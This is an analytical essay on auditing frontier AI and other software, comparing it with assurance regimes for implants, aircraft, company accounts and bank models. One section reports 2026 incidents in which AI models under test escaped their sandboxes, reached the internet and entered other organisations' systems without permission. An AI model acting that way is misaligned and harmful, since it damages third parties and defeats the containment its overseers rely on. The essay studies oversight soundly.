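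The auditor may start a month before the standards are ready, which is awkward. If the company asks the auditor to help write them, the auditor will later be judging its own advice, which California's new register forbids for covered audits. The auditor would do better to spend January learning how the company's systems work and leave the drafting to others.

The accord has some advantages over the laws. It applies to development as well as release and includes Meta. Its audits could begin a year before the Illinois ones, although so far the companies have promised only to hire the auditors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

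| | Illinois act | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with the act and the controls behind it | The model, for systemic risks | Whether the company's controls work |
| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | As part of the risk assessment before release, with exceptions | Auditor in place by 31 December 2026; no date for findings |
| Who receives the result | State authorities and, in redacted form, the public | AI Office | Committee of the company's board |
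| If the company does not comply | Civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation | Commission can enforce the AI Act's underlying duties | No legal penalty |

### Four levels of assurance

Under any of these three arrangements, a company could announce that independent experts had examined its safety work, even though the experts would have done very different amounts of work in each. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers how much the auditors accepted without verification.

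| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions | More about the company's systems and processes, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
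| AAL-4 | Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

To check the claim that outsiders can't copy a model's weights, an auditor at the first level might read the security policy and watch a demonstration. At the second level, it might also interview engineers and inspect the records of who opened the files. At the fourth, it would have to establish that those records are complete and that no second copy exists on an undisclosed server. Proving that something doesn't exist is much harder than inspecting what the company chooses to show, which helps explain why the top levels are still a research project.

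The paper calls for auditors to have access to the training process, governance records, staff interviews and the company's allocation of computing power, as well as the model. The allocation data could reveal training that the logs omit. If the chips ran at full capacity for 90 days and the training logs account for only 60, the auditor has reason to ask what the company trained in the other 30.

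Developers have good reasons not to hand all this over. The paper suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may see. This needs care, because a summary by the developer's own model would depend on the technology being audited.

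Because developers constantly change their models and software, the paper proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would examine aspects of the company that change slowly, such as how it makes decisions, at regular intervals, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that promote or perform such assessments, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, so their support for more access and more audits is unsurprising. But they admit that nobody can yet deliver the two highest levels. The scale would be useful even if every audit for the next few years reached only the first or second level, because a company could no longer present a short review of one model as an examination of the whole business.

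### What companies did with outside findings

An outside evaluator's finding makes a model safer only if the company acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies do. It identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

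The researchers classified 211 test results as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and could point to a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of them, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

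They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures don't show that companies ignored 154 warnings. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps because describing the fix would help attackers, or announce a safeguard without crediting the outsider who showed it was needed. The study also covers only published findings, and a company may be most willing to change a model when an evaluator reports a problem confidentially before release.

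Still, secrecy hardly justifies the current arrangement, because the public can't tell whether a fault was repaired without an announcement or never repaired. Evaluators could partly settle this by repeating the failed tests on later versions of the same models. If most of the faults had gone, that wouldn't prove that the reports caused the repairs, but it would make the 86% figure much less alarming.

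The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting faults and checking the corrections. The White House accord partly meets this recommendation on paper, since both the internal team and the board committee have to see that the company corrects problems, but both report within the company. The Digital Services Act comes closer because it sets a one-month deadline for answering an auditor's recommendations. An Illinois auditor could achieve something similar by listing last year's recommendations in each new report and noting what the company did about them.

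### Harm before release

Testing the CV tool on 2,000 past applications harms nobody, so it makes sense for the main duties to apply from the moment of sale. That reasoning doesn't hold for a test of whether an AI agent can hack, because the agent may hack someone during the test.

Several times in 2026, AI models under test went beyond their test environments. Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents, and Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic explained in September that its models' instructions had described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

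A report due only at release comes too late for the owner of such a system. The Illinois act requires one report of this kind, a transparency report that developers must publish before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Other parts of the act apply earlier. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers development and storage, and the framework must address the company's internal use of its models. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state.

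Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That would be much faster than in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026 and the government did not find out until September. The Illinois deadline would apply to a similar breach only if it counted as a critical safety incident, and a break-in that exposes some records falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

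Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's incidents. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory shouldn't need a conformity assessment for every experiment.

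Other parts of the act support the opposite reading. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also doesn't cover tests of a model already on the market or testing in real-world conditions. The argument from real-world testing is weaker than it looks, because the term refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to leave the laboratory.

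The Article 55 argument seems the stronger one for a company that already sells such models in the EU, but the text leaves doubt about a model that the company has never released. An official answer may come soon, as the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December.

Ordinary law applies to AI developers in any case. Duball describes a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke the state's law on computer access and fraud. They argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. A court can order compensation, but only after someone has suffered the harm and found out who caused it.

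An auditor could do more by examining dangerous tests before they start. It would check whether the test environment has any route to the internet, who is monitoring the test, and how quickly that person can stop it. The auditor has to be there before each test starts, and a yearly visit will miss most tests. A California bill announced in December 2026 would place auditors inside developers. These auditors could lose their independence, as an assessor permanently connected to the CV tool might, so the developer shouldn't decide how long they stay.

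## How older assurance regimes work and where they have failed

Regulators have previously relied on checkers who work for the company being checked. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, and it did so for the Boeing 737 MAX. The AI Act takes its notified bodies from EU product law, which uses them for medical devices. Proposals to inspect AI auditors resemble the system the United States set up for company auditors after the Enron scandal. In banks, staff who didn't build a mathematical model review it before anyone relies on it, much as an AI developer's internal safety team might.

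All four regimes have failed badly at least once. Lawmakers and regulators later reformed several of them, and AI proposals mostly copy the reformed versions.

| | EU medical devices | US aircraft | US company accounts | US bank models | AI under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company documents | Design, materials, risks, clinical evidence | Design, safety analyses, flight tests | Transactions, accounts, internal controls | Purpose, method, data, limits | Purpose, design, data, tests, risks |
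| Who checks | Notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | FAA, and maker's staff acting for it | Outside audit firm | Staff who did not build the model | Provider itself for most listed uses, notified body for others |
| Who pays the checker | Manufacturer | Manufacturer for its staff, public funds for the FAA | Audited company | Bank | Provider |
| Who oversees the checker | National authorities | FAA | Public inspector | Bank's board and bank supervisors | National authorities, sometimes the Commission |
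| What the checker may see | File, premises, products, purchase records | Designs, analyses and tests | Books, contracts, staff | Code, data and results, but less for bought models | Notified body: file, data, premises, and the model as a last resort |
| Who is liable | Manufacturer, and a negligent notified body if national law allows | Manufacturer, hardly ever the FAA | Company, its managers and a negligent auditor | Bank | Provider; no court has yet ruled on a notified body's liability for AI |

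### Medical devices and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. PIP's technical file named an approved silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil, but from October 2002 PIP filled implants with an unapproved gel made from industrial silicone. It kept its certificates until French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had PIP implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* gives an estimate of 300,000 women and cites more than 7,500 reported ruptures.

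TÜV's auditors could have found the fraud in PIP's purchase records. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP bought no approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but didn't add fake purchases of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and didn't notice that the records included no purchases of the implants' main ingredient.

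TÜV argued in court that noticing this would have meant picking the gel orders out of many others, allowing for old stock and comparing the result with the number of implants. It said it had no reason to do so without grounds for suspicion, and that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP systematically hid the evidence and that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud. Even if all this is true, TÜV could still have been careless. Its argument about old stock is also less convincing because the purchases stopped for a year rather than just falling.

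Courts took a decade to settle what TÜV had been obliged to do. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the device law of the time in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. It left national law to determine liability to patients.

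This rule seems circular, since the evidence that should have made TÜV read the business records was in those records. The French judges avoided this problem because TÜV's own auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit. Once it looked at the purchases, TÜV should have noticed the gap and made a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking NuSil about its deliveries would have been enough to confirm the suspicion.

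The women have waited a long time for compensation. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so the notified body, TÜV, was the main company left to sue. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 because their documents didn't show that they had the implant TÜV had certified. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence, but it set aside the award of damages and sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon, because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Aix court had awarded 13 other women an average of €16,555 each three months earlier, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

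Regulators responded to the scandal by changing how notified bodies work. In 2013, the European Commission issued a recommendation on how to carry out unannounced audits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, requires notified bodies to carry out these audits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies provides for periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones, which is odd given how PIP avoided discovery.

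### Waiting for a device certificate

The stricter regulation also requires more evidence from manufacturers and more work from notified bodies. By 28 February 2026, manufacturers had filed about 32,000 applications with 52 notified bodies, which had issued 18,010 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Applications include changes to existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates, so the difference of about 14,000 is not the number of devices awaiting certification.

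Among notified bodies that had certified both a quality management system and a product, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months from the signed contract to issue a certificate, and another 41% took longer. Manufacturers also contribute to the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports from a 2025 survey that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time on average. Better technical files would therefore shorten the wait, though a shortage of assessors may also keep some manufacturers from applying.

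RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules. The figure doesn't show whether the dropped products were unsafe or merely unprofitable. The EU has since set time limits for notified bodies, according to *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a guide by the consultancy I3CGlobal.

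If an assessment of the chest-scan software took 18 months, its manufacturer would have to sign a contract by February 2027 to finish before the AI duties start. Team-NB expects designation under the AI Act to begin around February 2027.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker has to show the FAA that a new model meets hundreds of safety requirements. The FAA agrees on a certification plan with the maker and decides which checks to keep for its own engineers. It delegates the rest to a unit of the maker's employees, who examine the tests and analyses and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. The maker pays these employees, and their colleagues and managers want the aircraft ready on time. Delegation gives the FAA engineers who know the design far better than an outsider could, and means it needs fewer of its own.

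The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth variant of a 1967 design. Its new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. It pushed the nose down after a false reading on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

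By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 Max certification work to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS. The inspector general also raised the question of whether the Boeing employees working for the FAA had faced undue pressure. AirInsight quotes a congressional report on several cases in which these employees failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Some had raised their concerns only within Boeing.

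The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing's management, Boeing's faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* is more troubling in one way, because it concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, yet the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS.

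Delegation probably doesn't fully explain why MCAS was approved. An FAA engineer with the same incomplete information and the same assumption about pilots could have approved it too. But Boeing's delegates had access that no outside auditor of an AI developer has yet been offered, and that access didn't help when they kept their concerns inside the company. If California places auditors inside AI developers, those auditors will need to be able to report directly to the regulator and be protected from the developer's managers.

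When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing, according to HSToday. A month later Congress made it illegal to interfere with delegated employees' work and barred the FAA from delegating certain checks on critical systems until it had examined the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Other changes took longer, and the FAA scheduled 13 of the inspector general's 14 recommendations for completion between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

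Despite the MAX, the regime has a good safety record. From February 2009 to January 2025, no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, even though the FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit, as do the accident investigators, who are independent of the FAA and publish their findings so that every manufacturer can learn from one company's crash.

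### Company accounts after Enron

Every company listed on a US stock exchange must hire an outside firm to audit its accounts. Enron, an energy company, hired Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that left out large debts held in partnerships. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and a month later it filed for bankruptcy.

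Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. The case is a warning for markets with few assessors, because regulators hesitate to ban one of four large audit firms and would hesitate more if only two firms could assess face recognition.

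Until then the profession had largely supervised itself, with audit firms reviewing one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed that in several ways:

- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.
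- Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor.
- The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.

Congress changed who chooses a company's auditor and who oversees that auditor, but the company still pays the auditor. This is the arrangement that critics of AI audits most often object to.

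PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. They choose some audits at random but most because they look risky, then go through the auditor's records. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

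| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all inspected firms, including much smaller ones, the share of reviewed audits found deficient was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. Inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six firms in 2025, and the Center for Audit Quality (2026), a trade body, reports that only one of the companies involved had to correct its accounts. Inspectors also favour risky audits, so the rates probably overstate how often ordinary audits are deficient.

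There is some reason to distrust the latest figures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The post suggests that the board removed some findings, but describes this as speculation.

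The firms have another explanation. EY, for instance, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The calculation also can't separate better audits from a change in which audits the inspectors picked. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the rates were already falling under the previous, stricter board. But there are other signs that the regulator has become more lenient. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, with penalties cut in half. Cohn's *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (2026) reports that the board has since eased its rules on how audit firms control their own quality.

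### Bank models and the 2026 guidance

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, spot money laundering and estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. In 2011 US regulators published guidance, SR 11-7, that asked banks to have their models challenged by people who hadn't built them. These validators examine the theory and data behind a model, check that it keeps working, and compare its predictions with what happened. They are usually employees of the same bank, so their independence depends on their pay, rank and whether the bank listens to them.

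Model validation failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's validators approved a new model of the daily risk in a portfolio of credit derivatives, although it ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. According to the bank's later investigation, one formula divided the change between two rates by their sum instead of their average. For rates of 100 and 110, it would give 4.8% (10 / 210) instead of 9.5% (10 / 105). The error halved the measured volatility and made the portfolio look safer while the traders' losses grew to about $6.2 billion. A validator who recalculated a few rows by hand would have caught the error, though it didn't cause the losses.

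Nobody seems to publish how many models validators reject or how many faults they miss, so this regime has a much smaller public record than the other three. Banks do have a strong reason to take validation seriously, since a bad model usually costs them their own money.

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks, describes the approach as risk-based in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

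The new guidance is weaker than its predecessor's reputation would suggest. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out, though it still covers other AI models. It therefore covers a conventional program that scores loan applicants but not a language model that reads their applications. Anyone who wants to copy bank validation for language models will have to adapt guidance that doesn't cover those models.

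### Where the likeness holds

A technical file is as useful for AI as for implants, provided that the assessor compares it with records from outside the company. PIP's file was in order, and only the purchases contradicted it. An assessor of the CV tool could check its file against the language model supplier's bills in an afternoon, without access to any model. If the file states that version 3.2 sends every CV to one model, but the supplier billed the seller for 50,000 requests to a cheaper one, the seller would need to explain the discrepancy.

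Separating the people who build from the people who check makes sense for AI too, and the older regimes show how much separation is enough to help. Sarbanes-Oxley separated auditors from the companies they audit much less than the Gujarat experiment did, where polluters no longer chose or paid their auditors. Bank validators work for the same employer as the people who build the models. The AI Act's internal control requires even less separation, since the seller of the CV tool can let the people who built it do the assessment. A vendor with ten employees could still ask two of them to stay out of development and look for faults.

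Oversight of auditors is the part of these older regimes most worth copying, and the part AI assurance most lacks. BDO's deficiency rate fell from 86% to 60% before the change of leadership at the PCAOB, and public reports naming the firm probably contributed. No one regularly inspects a sample of New York's bias audits in this way. The Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement came close, but it was a one-off and mainly examined the city's department rather than the auditors.

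The doubts about the 2025 results don't weaken this argument much, since an outsider could raise them only because the PCAOB has to publish each firm's results. An AI inspector should also publish each firm's results, explain how it chose the audits, and report how many draft findings it dropped after a firm objected. With the number of dropped findings, readers could have answered most of the blog's questions.

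### Where it breaks down

The most common objection to copying older regimes is that assessors have no agreed way to measure some important properties of AI systems, and it is partly right. A laboratory can establish whether an implant contains the approved gel. An assessor of the CV tool can calculate an impact ratio but has no agreed way to measure whether the tool overlooks good applicants. There is also no agreed test for a frontier model's ability to help with a weapon.

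Financial auditors face a milder version of the problem. They have to judge a company's estimate of what a patent will earn over the next ten years, which nobody can measure. Their standards specify what evidence an auditor needs before accepting the company's figure, and inspectors can check whether the auditor had it. Poor testing of estimates was among the most common weaknesses that the PCAOB found at BDO and Grant Thornton. AI standards could also start by specifying evidence. They could, for example, require an assessor to draw its own sample and report how many applicants were in each group, even before anyone agrees on what a fair ranking is.

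The feedback that older regimes get from their failures is harder to replace. Investigators arrive within hours of a plane crash, and a patient with a ruptured implant goes to a surgeon. A CV tool that wrongly ranks thousands of women lower causes no such visible event, so lawmakers may never get the kind of scandal that made them repair the rules in aviation and accounting.

AI systems can also change faster than older regimes certify products. A tool updated monthly would go through 13 to 18 versions in the time most notified bodies take to certify a device's quality management system. Regulators have ways of handling change, such as the FDA's approval of planned changes to medical software, but the MAX shows what can go wrong when each variant builds on the approval of the last. An opinion on a company's accounts avoids this problem because it covers a year that has ended, and readers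 don't take it as a promise about the next one. Reports on AI could similarly cover the versions in use between two dates. They would protect fewer people in advance than a certificate valid for four years seems to, but the certificate's protection is doubtful if the product keeps changing.

The comparison with AI is weakest for unforeseen uses. An implant has one purpose, and an airline can't let a pilot fly the 737 MAX without training for that type. Even so, Boeing misjudged what trained pilots would do. The supplier of a general-purpose model has to anticipate how strangers will use it, including for tasks the supplier has never considered. Bank validators avoid much of this difficulty because they work for the bank that uses the model and can ask which decisions it will influence.

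Of the companies involved with the CV tool, the employer is most like a bank, because it knows what it uses the tool for and could have its own staff test it on real applications. But it has much less reason than a bank to pay for a validator unless the law makes it liable for what the tool does. A bank that relies on a bad credit model loses money on the loans, while an employer with a bad CV tool still fills the job, and most of the harm falls on applicants it never met.
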